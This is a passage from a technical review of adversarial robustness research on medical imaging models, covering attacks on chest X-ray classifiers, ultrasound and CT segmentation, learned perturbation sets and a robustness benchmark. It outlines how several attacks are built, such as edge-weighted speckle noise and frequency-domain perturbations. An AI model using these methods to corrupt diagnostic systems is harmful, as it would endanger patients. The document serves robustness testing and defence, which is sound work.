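In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (2023), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues challenged reports that attacks on X-ray classifiers always succeed. Each of the 16 earlier papers they reviewed used only one X-ray dataset, and nine used only two classes. Real X-rays often show several diseases, and radiologists may disagree about them. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore tested networks that score 18 diseases, and checked whether the highest-scoring disease was still correct after 25 steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255.

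A network trained on the NIH dataset, which Ma and colleagues had also used, was still correct on 13.8% of NIH images under attack. A network of the same design trained on CheXpert was correct on only 1.6%. The NIH network was correct on 34.4% of CheXpert images. Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that robustness varies greatly with the training data and that a 100% attack success rate is "far from true".

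Their results suggest that the attack missed many failures. When they raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1%, the same sign of a weak search as in Budathoki and Dhakal's experiments. They suggest that 25 steps may have been too few. In another experiment, they pushed the networks towards diseases that rarely occur with the original one, and the NIH network's accuracy fell from 13.8% to 2.7%. If the budget was the same, its true robust accuracy was at most 2.7%.

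Perturbations made on other networks left the NIH network with a score of about 15.7%, almost as low as the white-box figure. This may mean the perturbations transferred well, or that the network's top answer was often wrong to begin with. We can't tell which, because the tables don't give the same score for unchanged images. The study makes a good case for testing several datasets and for counting diagnostic errors by their consequences, but it gives little evidence that these networks are robust.

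Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested more combinations than any of the earlier studies. They used four medical datasets, seven networks including three transformers, seven attacks and five L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, with 3,500 settings in total. They counted an attack as successful if the network's answer was wrong after the perturbation. For convolutional networks under white-box attack, the success rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1% across all budgets. For transformers, it was at least 99.5%. The success rate was almost uncorrelated with the perturbation's L2 length and with two measures of visible damage.

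In Curl and colleagues' tests, success rates stayed flat as the perturbation budget grew, probably because the networks were wrong about most images before any attack. The networks had ImageNet weights and no further training on medical images, so they had never learned the diseases they were supposed to recognise. This explanation is simpler than Curl and colleagues' conclusion that success rate and perturbation size capture different aspects of an attack. Even properly trained networks might have given flat rates, because the smallest budget was twice the one at which Ma and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to almost zero. The results are therefore weak evidence of how trained medical classifiers fail.

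Despite these doubts, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, repeated the original claim that medical images may be more susceptible than photographs because scans are highly standardised and their foregrounds and backgrounds overlap.

### What pretrained networks share

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested whether perturbations built on a substitute network transfer better to the attacked network when both were pretrained on ImageNet. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and changed each pixel by at most about 2.5 brightness levels. The table shows the attacked network's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks, when the substitute had the same architecture and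 training images.

| Both networks | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, attacked | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| From scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| From scratch, attacked | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Attacks on retinal photographs were damaging without pretraining, but with it they reduced the AUC to 0, meaning that the network ranked every diseased eye below every healthy one. When the substitute and target networks had different architectures, the AUC was 0.24 with pretraining and 0.55 without. Pretraining made attacks less effective on lymph node images, where it hadn't improved accuracy. Attacks also transferred less well when the substitute was trained on different patients' images.

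Pretraining therefore explains part of what an outside attacker can do, but a model can be vulnerable to white-box attacks without it. Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNet-50 started from random weights and still fell below 1% on X-rays.

These transfer results suggest that two networks share directions at the same image. They aren't evidence that different images share directions on the same network, which a tester needs in order to use one small subspace for every patient. The universal perturbations described in the previous section are evidence of this, at least for a single direction.

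Bortsova and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of their perturbations at random. At this budget, the shuffled versions had almost no effect, which confirms that the arrangement of the changes matters, not only their size. Shuffling destroys both a perturbation's alignment with the gradient and any low-rank structure, so we can't tell from this control which of the two made the attack work. Shuffling whole rows and whole columns would be more informative because it rearranges the pattern but leaves every singular value unchanged.

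### A fixed direction inside the network

Ma and colleagues found that attacks on medical images are easy to detect. A simple detector based on a network's last-layer features (the numbers from which the network computes its final scores) separated attacked images from normal ones with an AUC above 98%. Similar detectors often had AUCs below 80% against some attacks on photographs.

Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, give a partial explanation. Suppose a network has two classes and computes each score as a weighted sum of its last-layer features. Feature i has weight wᵢ₀ for class 0 and wᵢ₁ for class 1, and the network gives class 1 a probability of p₁. An attacker who wants the answer "class 1" lowers the loss −log p₁. The gradient of that loss with respect to feature i is

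(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁).

The first factor changes during the attack but is always positive, and the weights are fixed. The loss therefore falls fastest when the features move in the direction given by the difference between the two sets of weights, and this direction is the same at every step and for every image. Yao and colleagues confirmed that different attacks, and different steps of one attack, changed the features in similar ways.

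The proof doesn't depend on what the images show, so it also applies to a network that separates cats from dogs. The guarantee is weaker with more than two classes, because it then covers only the features whose weight is largest for the class the attacker wants. Many medical tasks have two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten and ImageNet has 1,000, so medical features could appear to move more consistently simply because there are fewer classes.

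Yao and colleagues used BIM to raise or lower a network's average feature value as much as possible. The features of retinal photographs and chest X-rays changed much more than those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The features of attacked medical images therefore end up further from those of unattacked images, which makes the attacks easier to detect.

A single direction among the features can correspond to many directions among the pixels. For example, a network might classify two-pixel pictures using one feature, z = x₁² + x₂², and change its answer when z is large enough. Every attack raises z, and the fastest way to do so is to brighten the first pixel at the picture (1, 0) and the second pixel at (0, 1). The same kind of feature with 150,528 pixel values would give gradients in 150,528 directions. The result of Yao and colleagues is compatible with a small shared subspace of perturbations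 but doesn't imply one, and it has no bearing on matrix rank.

### Separating fragility from low rank

None of the experiments in this section measured the matrix rank of perturbations on medical images or how much of the gradients' variation a few directions capture. Both measurements would be straightforward on networks like those of Ma and colleagues. Their retinal test set has 10,644 images, so a tester could compute the leading gradient directions on half of them and measure how closely the gradients on the other half align with those directions. The singular values of each PGD perturbation would show its rank, which the tester could compare with that of random noise. Repeating both measurements on a network trained to separate two ImageNet classes would show whether any structure comes from the medical images or from having only two classes.

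Without such measurements, a tester can easily mistake fragility for low-dimensional structure. In the earlier example of a subspace with an alignment of 0.1, a search with a budget of 1 found no failure for an image 0.5 from the decision boundary. If the image were only 0.05 from the boundary, the nearest failure in the subspace would be 0.5 away, and the same search would succeed. A restricted attack could therefore fool a fragile medical network on almost every image, even if its directions were no better than random ones.

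## Ultrasound and CT segmentation

The region that a segmentation model marks, such as a tumour, is called its mask. Tests of these models usually report the Dice score. If A is the set of pixels in the mask and B is the set that a radiologist marked, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The Dice score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the correct region is a 50-by-50-pixel square in a 256-by-256 image, and the model marks a square of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The squares share 2,000 of their 2,500 pixels, so the score is 0.8, although 98.5% of the pixels in the image are labeled correctly. If both squares are only 10 by 10 pixels, the same shift gives a score of 0, although 99.7% of the pixels are labeled correctly.

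### Why the class-count bound no longer helps

Liu and colleagues' class-count bound limits the smallest harmful perturbation of an image to at most as many dimensions as the model has outputs. This bound rules out most directions only if the model has far fewer outputs than inputs.

A segmentation model outputs a score for every pixel, so its Jacobian has a row for every pixel. A 256-by-256 greyscale image with one kind of region to mark gives 65,536 inputs and 65,536 outputs, so the bound rules out nothing. For example, a model that marks every pixel brighter than some threshold has the identity matrix as its Jacobian. Its rows are all independent, and changing a pixel's label requires changing that pixel. The bound doesn't help with three-dimensional scans either. A block of 96 by 96 by 96 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) has 884,736 inputs, and a model that sorts them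 into 14 classes has about 12.4 million outputs.

This rank is inferred from the number of outputs, not measured. A trained network's scores for neighbouring pixels probably rise and fall together, so a few thousand directions might account for most of the Jacobian. A tester could check this by computing the Jacobian's singular values, but none of the studies in this section did.

### Two attacks on thyroid ultrasound

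In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested two narrow perturbation sets designed for ultrasound. They used video clips of 192 thyroid nodules (lumps in the thyroid gland) from 167 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the nodules. They trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on 140 nodules and attacked one image of each of the 31 nodules kept for the final test.

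The attacker could see only the model's mask and could make up to 500 queries per clip to search for the perturbation that gave the lowest Dice score against the radiologist's outline. A tester has that outline, but an outside attacker would have to draw one.

One attack imitates speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound images:

1. Measure each pixel's distance from the edge of the model's mask, and give the most weight to pixels in a band near that edge.
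2. Generate random noise with roughly the statistics of speckle, and blur it slightly.
3. Multiply the noise by the weights, by an overall strength between 0.03 and 0.20, and by the image itself. Add the result to the image.

The other attack uses the Fourier transform to write the image as a sum of waves. It then randomly shifts the phases of the waves in a band of middle frequencies, which moves their peaks and troughs. The band's lower limit is between 5 and 38 cycles per image, and its upper limit is between 38 and 102. The highest frequency a 256-pixel image can hold is 128 cycles per image.

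The table shows averages over the 31 images. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows and is 1 if they are identical.

| Measure | No attack | Speckle-like noise | Phase changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Share of pixels labelled correctly | 95% | 92% | 94% |
| SSIM | 1 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| L2 length of the perturbation | 0 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
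| Largest change to a pixel, in brightness levels | 0 | 69 | 23 |

The speckle attack did much more damage, but the effect varied widely. The Dice score fell by 0.04 on one clip and by 0.78 on another. The attack succeeded on all 31 clips if any fall in the score counts as a success.

It is hard to say which attack used the smaller perturbations. The speckle perturbations were larger in both norms but less visible according to SSIM, probably because SSIM averages over the whole image and they leave most of it unchanged. A change of 69 brightness levels close to the nodule's edge might also make the edge harder for a radiologist to find. In that case, part of the fall in Dice would come from a harder image rather than a mistake by the model. Dietrich and McShannon did not ask radiologists to outline the attacked images.

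Both sets are high-dimensional, even though only a few settings define them, such as the strength and the width of the band, because each candidate also contains a new noise pattern with a random number for every pixel. Blurring the speckle noise lowers its participation ratio, the measure of dimension used earlier for class regions, from 65,536 to roughly 4,600, and concentrating the noise near an edge lowers the ratio further. Even then, the noise has far too many dimensions for 500 random draws to explore.

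As described, the search draws all its settings at random and doesn't use earlier results to choose later candidates. The Dice scores of 0.47 and 0.65 are therefore upper bounds on what the model would score under the worst perturbation in each set. The study also has no control that applies one unselected noise pattern per image, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in Dice score came from the search and how much any noise of that strength would have caused.

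### What filtering repaired

Dietrich and McShannon then tried three ways of cleaning the attacked images. One blurred each image and applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The other two averaged the model's output over five randomly altered copies. All three left the Dice score on unattacked images almost unchanged.

Against speckle-like noise, the blur and median filter raised the score from 0.47 to 0.57, recovering about 36% of the loss from the attack. The other methods recovered 28% and 29%. No method significantly improved the score against phase changes, with gains of only 0.01 to 0.02.

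Dietrich and McShannon conclude that preprocessing partly works against the speckle attack but not against the frequency attack. The second claim is less certain than it sounds. The frequency attack lowered the score by only 0.11, so recovering 36% of the loss, as with the speckle attack, would have raised the score by 0.04. That gain is within the 95% confidence interval for the blur and median filter (−0.03 to +0.05). With 31 images, the study can't rule out that filtering repairs the same share of the damage from both attacks.

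Under the phase attack, filtering restored 88% of the lost recall, the share of the true nodule that the model marks, but it probably didn't repair the damage from the attack. On unattacked images, filtering also raised recall from 0.76 to 0.81 and lowered precision, the share of the marked area that is correct, by the same amount. The filter evidently makes the model mark larger areas whether or not the image was attacked.

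Dietrich and McShannon also made the perturbations against the unprotected model and only then filtered the perturbed images, which they describe as realistic for a defense that a hospital adds later without the attacker's knowledge. But an attacker who queries the protected system sees the filtered output and would automatically select perturbations that survive the filter. The recovery figures are therefore probably too optimistic for a system that stays open to queries. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that the figures also come from one U-Net and one dataset.

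### Speckle and the choice of coordinates

Speckle also exposes a problem with the idea of a shared subspace. It arises because echoes from many tiny structures in the tissue interfere with one another, and its strength grows with the brightness of the image. In the simplest model, the scanner records x(1 + n) instead of x, where n is a noise pattern and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The perturbation is then

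δ = x · n,

so the same noise pattern produces a different perturbation for every image.

For two-pixel images and the pattern n = (0.1, −0.1), δ is (0.08, −0.02) for the image (0.8, 0.2) and (0.02, −0.08) for the image (0.2, 0.8). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the only fixed subspace that contains both is the whole plane, even though a single pattern generated them. In general, if no entry of n is zero, the perturbations that one pattern produces across a set of images span as many dimensions as the images themselves. A tester who ran PCA on these perturbations could easily conclude that harmful speckle has no simple structure.

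Matrix rank has the same problem. Vertical stripes have rank 1, but multiplying a full-rank image by stripes with no zero values gives a full-rank perturbation.

Taking logarithms removes the dependence on the image:

log(x(1 + n)) = log x + log(1 + n).

In the example, the change is now (0.095, −0.105) for both images, so they share a single direction. Whether the perturbations are low-dimensional therefore depends on the coordinates the tester uses to describe them.

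To remove speckle, *Subspace-based technique for speckle noise reduction in ultrasound images* (Yahya, Kamel and Malik, 2014) takes the logarithm of each image, splits the space into a part that contains the signal and a part that contains only noise, discards the noise-only part, and then undoes the logarithm. In this analysis, the clean image occupies only some of the dimensions, but the noise fills all of them. Taking the logarithm turns each speckle pattern into one direction, but the set of all possible speckle patterns still has as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

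Logarithms aren't always the right choice either, because scanners usually compress brightness logarithmically before displaying an image. For such images, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Nonlocal total variation based on symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use noise proportional to the square root of the brightness, x + √x · η. Taking square roots then approximately separates the noise from the brightness, as logarithms do in the simpler model, because √(x + √x · η) is close to √x + η/2 when the noise is small.

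Neither change of coordinates fully simplifies the thyroid attack. The attack multiplies the image by noise, so taking logarithms removes the effect of brightness. But it weights that noise according to the edge of the model's own mask, so a pattern centred on one patient's nodule would miss another's. A tester who wanted a small shared set of perturbations would also have to align the nodules.

Using logarithmic coordinates also changes the size limit. If the logarithm of every pixel's brightness has the same limit, a pixel of brightness 0.8 can change ten times as much as one of 0.08, and a completely black pixel has no logarithm. Results in logarithmic coordinates are therefore not directly comparable with results in an ordinary L2 or L∞ ball.

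### Frequency bands in three-dimensional scans

Several attacks on CT and MRI scans use frequencies as their coordinates. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called VAFA, which works like image compression. It cuts a scan into cubes and computes the three-dimensional cosine transform of each. It rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size, using gradients to choose the step sizes that hurt the segmentation most. With a step of 20, a coefficient of 47 becomes 40 and a coefficient of 8 becomes 0.

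VAFA has one adjustable step size per voxel, so working with frequencies does not make the search smaller. But it does find perturbations that training against ordinary attacks does not protect against. UNETR, trained on PGD examples, had a Dice score of 0.66 on abdominal CT scans under PGD but 0.42 under VAFA. No L∞ budget limits VAFA, so it is not surprising that training inside an L∞ ball gave little protection against it. When Hanif and colleagues trained UNETR against VAFA, with an added term that kept its outputs on clean and attacked scans similar in frequency, it scored 0.65 under PGD and 0.66 under VAFA.

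Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, compared the two attacks on six networks and four datasets, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for PGD. The table shows the average drop in Dice score. The last two columns show the results for perturbations made on UNet and tested on the other five networks.

| Scans | PGD | VAFA | PGD, transferred | VAFA, transferred |
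|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT (BTCV) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Abdominal CT (AbdomenCT-1k) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Heart MRI (ACDC) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Head and neck tumours (Hecktor) | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

VAFA was stronger on abdominal organs, and PGD was stronger on the other two datasets. Transferred PGD perturbations had almost no effect on three of the four datasets, while transferred VAFA perturbations kept most of their effect.

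To see which frequencies mattered, Malik and colleagues filtered the perturbations and added back only certain bands. For VAFA, the low frequencies caused most of the damage on every network. The widest low band covered the lowest 32 of 96 frequencies along each axis, which is 3.7% of all coefficients. The tendency was weaker for PGD, whose high frequencies also noticeably lowered the Dice score on AbdomenCT-1k and heart MRI.

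The VAFA result follows partly from how the attack works. Rounding a small coefficient to zero changes it only by its own size, and the high-frequency coefficients of a scan are mostly small. VAFA therefore can't put much of its perturbation into high frequencies, however sensitive the network is to them. PGD doesn't have this restriction, so its results are better evidence about the networks. The "high" band also includes the whole middle band, because it contains everything above the lowest 16 frequencies, so damage from attacking it may not come from the finest detail.

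*On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that can target low, middle or high frequencies. It multiplies the frequency coefficients by learned noise instead of rounding them. Like speckle, this noise depends on the image. Hanif and colleagues tested the attack on three networks, using abdominal CT and heart MRI, and report that it transfers better than earlier attacks and takes less computation. A change of 10% moves a coefficient of 100 by 10 and a coefficient of 1 by 0.1, so an equal relative limit in every band allows larger changes at low frequencies, where the coefficients are largest. A fair comparison between bands would give each the same L2 budget.

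These experiments support including low-frequency perturbations in tests of abdominal CT segmentation, especially if the attacker has to rely on transfer. They are evidence against testing only low frequencies, especially on heart MRI, where PGD did nearly twice as much damage as VAFA and its high frequencies were also harmful. They are also evidence against assuming that harmful perturbations are mainly fine grain that a blur would remove. The thyroid study doesn't justify restricting ultrasound tests to middle frequencies, because Dietrich and McShannon tried no other band. All these attacks tailor the perturbation to each scan, so they provide little evidence about universal perturbations for segmentation, which Budathoki and Dhakal failed to find.

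### Finding an object and judging whether it is there

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a U-Net that stands in for a human reader when hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT scans, in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*. The network takes images of a plastic test object with small cylinders inside. Instead of a mask, one part of the network outputs a rating from 0 to 3 for how certain it is that a cylinder is visible, and another part outputs the cylinder's position. Balli and colleagues call these tasks classification and localization.

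The network has only three outputs: one certainty score and two coordinates. The class-count bound therefore limits the smallest perturbation at each image to at most three of 65,536 dimensions. The bound depends on the number of outputs, so it applies whether or not the network is a U-Net.

A single gradient-sign step changed the certainty rating on up to about 75% of images, with perturbations that Balli and colleagues describe as imperceptible. Attacks on the position estimate succeeded on about 25% of images with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. Balli and colleagues suggest that the U-Net's design makes its position estimates more stable. But the two tasks also define failure differently. The rating fails when the score crosses into the next of four levels, while the position estimate fails only if it moves beyond a limit that depends on the size of the cylinder.

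The gap also disappeared under the C&W attack, which succeeded on 52% of images for classification and 55% for localization. The attack seems to have worked poorly, so this doesn't show that the tasks are equally robust. C&W has no fixed size limit and could have used the same perturbations as the single gradient step, yet that step fooled the classifier far more often. To run C&W, Balli and colleagues had to convert the network's continuous score into four artificial class scores, which may have made the gradients less useful.

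The same weakness makes their defense look better than it is. After adversarial training on the classification task, the C&W attack's success rate fell from 52% to 7%, but a single gradient step of 0.1 (on a 0-to-1 brightness scale) still succeeded on about 60% of images.

Training against classification attacks also made the position harder to attack, particularly with small perturbations. The two tasks share a feature extractor, so they may share some sensitive directions at a given image. They don't share all of them, since adding localization attacks to the training further lowered the success rate of attacks on the position. A tester who attacked only the certainty rating could therefore miss perturbations that move the cylinder without changing the rating.

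## Perturbation sets built from recorded image variation

Low rank, shared directions and frequency bands are guesses about where a model is weak. A tester can instead start from changes that images undergo in use, such as dimmer light, a shaking camera or a patient moving during a scan. Locus Lab (2020), a machine-learning research group, points out that a small norm ball leaves out many of these changes, while a ball large enough to hold them also contains many that would never occur. There is also no simple formula for the set of all pictures of one street in different weather. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, therefore proposed learning the perturbation set from examples.

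### Learning the set from pairs

The training data are pairs of images, an original x and a changed version x̃. Wong and Kolter used them to train a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

- The **encoder** takes both images and describes the change between them as a code, a list of a few hundred numbers. It outputs a normal distribution over codes rather than a single one.
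- The **prior** takes only the original and outputs the distribution of codes to expect for it.
- The **decoder** takes the original and a code and produces a changed image.

Training rewards the decoder for reproducing x̃ and penalises the encoder when its distribution differs from the prior's. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it keeps the codes of real changes close together. The learned set is then every image the decoder g can produce from codes within a latent radius ε:

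S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior's mean and spread. Subtracting x from each image gives the perturbation set Δ, which differs from input to input. It is a curved family, like the decoder outputs that guided the query attacks described earlier. Those attacks could leave the family, but here the family is the whole test. PGD can search it by changing u instead of the pixel values.

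Wong and Kolter chose the radius by encoding pairs they had kept out of training and taking the largest distance between an encoder mean and the prior mean, measured in units of the prior's spread. They preferred a set that was too large to one that was too small, because a small set could leave out real changes. Because the radius is the largest distance found, a single unusual pair can greatly enlarge the set. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 28, although three quarters of the codes lay within 10.2.

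### Two requirements

Wong and Kolter require a learned perturbation set to have two properties. The first, the necessary subset property, is that the set contains a close copy of each recorded change x̃. The set of all possible images would meet this requirement, so they add the sufficient likelihood property, which is that random draws from the set have a high enough average likelihood of producing x̃.

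They prove that good training gives the first property. Suppose that codes drawn from the encoder's distribution reproduce x̃ with an average squared error of E. Choose r so that a standard normal distribution has a share 1 − α of its probability within distance r of its centre. If every code in the corresponding region around the encoder's mean had an error above E/(1 − α), the average would exceed E. At least one code in that region therefore has an error of E/(1 − α) or less. The KL penalty limits how far the encoder's distribution can lie from the prior's and how much wider it can be, so this code is inside the learned set if the latent radius is at least

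ε = B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k).

Here Kᵢ bounds the divergence for the i-th number in the code, and B is a constant that depends on these bounds.

A second theorem bounds the average error over random draws from the set, but the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the divergences. The CIFAR-10 model had an average KL divergence of 69, which makes that factor at least e⁶⁹, or about 10³⁰. The bound is therefore too large to be useful for this model, and evidence for the second property has to come from measurements.

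Neither theorem limits how unrealistic the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a spike of height a and width 2/a². As a grows, the average error shrinks towards zero while the maximum grows without limit. Similarly, a decoder that is accurate on average can produce nonsense for a few codes, and an attack that searches for the highest loss may well find them.

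The measured copies were also only rough matches. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error between a corrupted image and its copy in the set was 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of about 18 brightness levels per pixel value, more than twice the usual L∞ budget of 8. Locus Lab argues that the worst loss in the set is an upper bound on the worst loss over the recorded changes. With differences this large, the bound holds only approximately, because a model could classify the copy correctly and still fail on the recorded image.

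### Corruptions and changes of lighting

For their main experiment, Wong and Kolter used CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 photographs that software has corrupted in standard ways. The corruptions are realistic, but they are simulated rather than recorded by cameras. Wong and Kolter used 12 of them at the highest severity: four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. This gave 600,000 corrupted training images.

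The table compares five classifiers. The last two columns show accuracy under 50 steps of PGD within latent radii of 3.9 and 10.2, which contain half and three quarters of the codes. The "unseen" column covers three corruptions that the researchers left out of training: Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

| Training | Unchanged | Corrupted | Unseen | Worst case, 3.9 | Worst case, 10.2 |
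|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random decoder outputs | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst decoder outputs found by PGD | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| PGD in an L∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

The second and last rows show how far average and worst-case results can diverge. On ordinary corrupted images, the network trained on corrupted images scored 16.5 points higher than the L∞-trained network, which was trained only on small pixel changes. Under attack at radius 3.9, it scored 13.5 points lower, even though it had been trained on the same corruptions that the attacker could choose among and blend.

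Training on the learned set improved both kinds of result. It also gave higher accuracy on unchanged images than training on the corrupted images did, though slightly lower accuracy than standard training. Locus Lab emphasises this gain, noting that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images.

The second experiment used real photographs from the Multi-Illumination dataset, which contains about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. No version of a scene counts as the original, so Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. They then tested networks that label each pixel with its material, such as wood or fabric.

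A network trained under one fixed light labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly across the test lighting, and 14.9% under the worst lighting that PGD found in the full set. Training on all the recorded lighting raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%. Adversarial training on the learned set raised worst-case accuracy further, to 35.4%, but lowered average accuracy to 41.7%. At the full radius, the attack began to produce dark shadows that obscured objects in the scene, so some of the lost accuracy may come from images in which a person couldn't identify the material either.

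Wong and Kolter also used randomised smoothing, the certification method described earlier, adding noise to the latent code instead of the pixels. The resulting network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly and had certificates for 12.4% at a radius that covers half of the lighting codes. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with the most noise certified 39.4% of images at radius 3.9, but that network's accuracy on the three unseen corruptions was 65.0%, lower than with standard training.

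### What the training pairs leave out

A learned set can miss a kind of change if the training pairs don't contain it. Suppose the images from a two-pixel camera vary only in exposure, and every recorded change adds the same amount to both pixels. The learned set is then the line of perturbations (t, t). A classifier with the score x₁ − x₂ would be robust to every perturbation on this line, because the two changes cancel. A speck of dust that darkens only the first pixel could still change its prediction.

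Wong and Kolter left out CIFAR-10-C's three noise corruptions because they resemble the perturbations in a norm ball, and didn't report how their networks handled them. The unseen corruptions they tested were another blur, another weather effect and another digital effect, so the good results on these don't show that the method would cope with a new kind of change.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this kind of generalisation more directly. They built 512 training schemes from combinations of nine simple image edits and measured how close each scheme came to each CIFAR-10-C corruption in a network's feature space. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so networks did better on corruptions that resembled their training edits. For example, training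 on overlaid, shifted copies of an image helped against motion blur because the copies look blurred, while training on colour changes didn't help.

Mintun and colleagues then made new corruptions that looked unlike the standard ones. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on these, although some still beat ordinary training. In another experiment, networks learned to handle impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, well even when only a very small share of their training images contained it. A few training examples may therefore be enough for a rare kind of change, but a network trained without any can handle that change poorly.

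A small radius can also exclude changes that the pairs contain. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 model, different corruptions lie at different distances from the centre of the latent space. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The results at 3.9 therefore mostly measure robustness to the kinds of corruption closest to the centre, rather than to half of each kind.

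A certificate doesn't solve this problem. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) join the decoder and the classifier into one network and try to prove that no code within the radius changes the answer. Decoders often end in an S-shaped function that most verifiers handle poorly, so they enclose the curve between straight lines, which are easier to analyse but can produce false counterexamples. When one appears, they tighten the lines to rule it out and try again.

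Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the decoder. When a proof fails, a person can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the decoder produced an unrealistic image. When a proof succeeds, there is no counterexample to check, and the proof doesn't cover any change the decoder never learned. One remedy is to add the missing change later. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that learned models of different kinds of variation can be combined and can be reused on new datasets without retraining.

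### Forty kinds of change in medical images

Another option is to list the changes by hand. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, did this for medical foundation models, large pretrained models that hospitals or researchers can adapt to many tasks. They programmed 12 general perturbations that apply to any image:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and speckle.
- **Loss of quality:** Gaussian blur, motion blur, brightness, contrast, JPEG compression and pixelation.
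- **Geometry:** rotation, scaling and translation.

Another 28 imitate faults of particular imaging methods. The table gives the main examples. The list on Cui and colleagues' project page includes haze in angiography, the imaging of blood vessels.

| Imaging method | Simulated artefacts |
|---|---|
| CT | Streaks from metal; cupping, which makes the middle of an object look too dark |
| MRI | Gradual brightness changes across the image; ghosting, or faint repeated copies |
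| Ultrasound | Shadows behind dense structures; repeated echoes |
| Pathology | Differences in tissue stain |
| Endoscopy | Bright reflections; bubbles |
| OCT | Shadows; blinks; defocus |
| X-ray | Scatter; exposure changes; grid patterns |
| Angiography | Haze |

To compare such different changes, Cui and colleagues adjusted their strength using SSIM, the measure of image similarity from the thyroid study. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, SSIM in a small window is

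SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] · [2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the two images, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Level 1 is an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98, level 2 is 0.80 to 0.89, level 3 is 0.70 to 0.79, level 4 is 0.60 to 0.69, and level 5 is 0.50 to 0.59. For each perturbation, a binary search looks for settings that give the right SSIM.

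Some perturbations never reach level 5, probably because a large brightness change can count as mild under the formula. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the second factor at 1, and even doubling the mean brightness lowers the first factor only to 0.8.

Images with the same SSIM can also differ in how difficult they are for a model. On this scale, the speckle-like attack from the thyroid study would be level 1 and the phase attack level 2, yet the speckle attack did much more damage. SSIM doesn't measure medical importance, since a small bubble that covers a polyp may barely change the image's average SSIM.

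### Results for segmentation and question answering

Cui and colleagues tested two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, on skin photographs, endoscopy images, brain MRI, and two tasks on eye images used to assess glaucoma. They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the model's mask and the correct mask overlap divided by the total area the two masks cover together. A Dice score of 0.8 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.67.

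The average drop in IoU depended on the adaptation method. It was 0.025 after retraining all the weights, 0.029 after retraining only the decoder, 0.033 after adding small adapter layers, and 0.048 with LoRA, which limits the rank of the changes to the weights.

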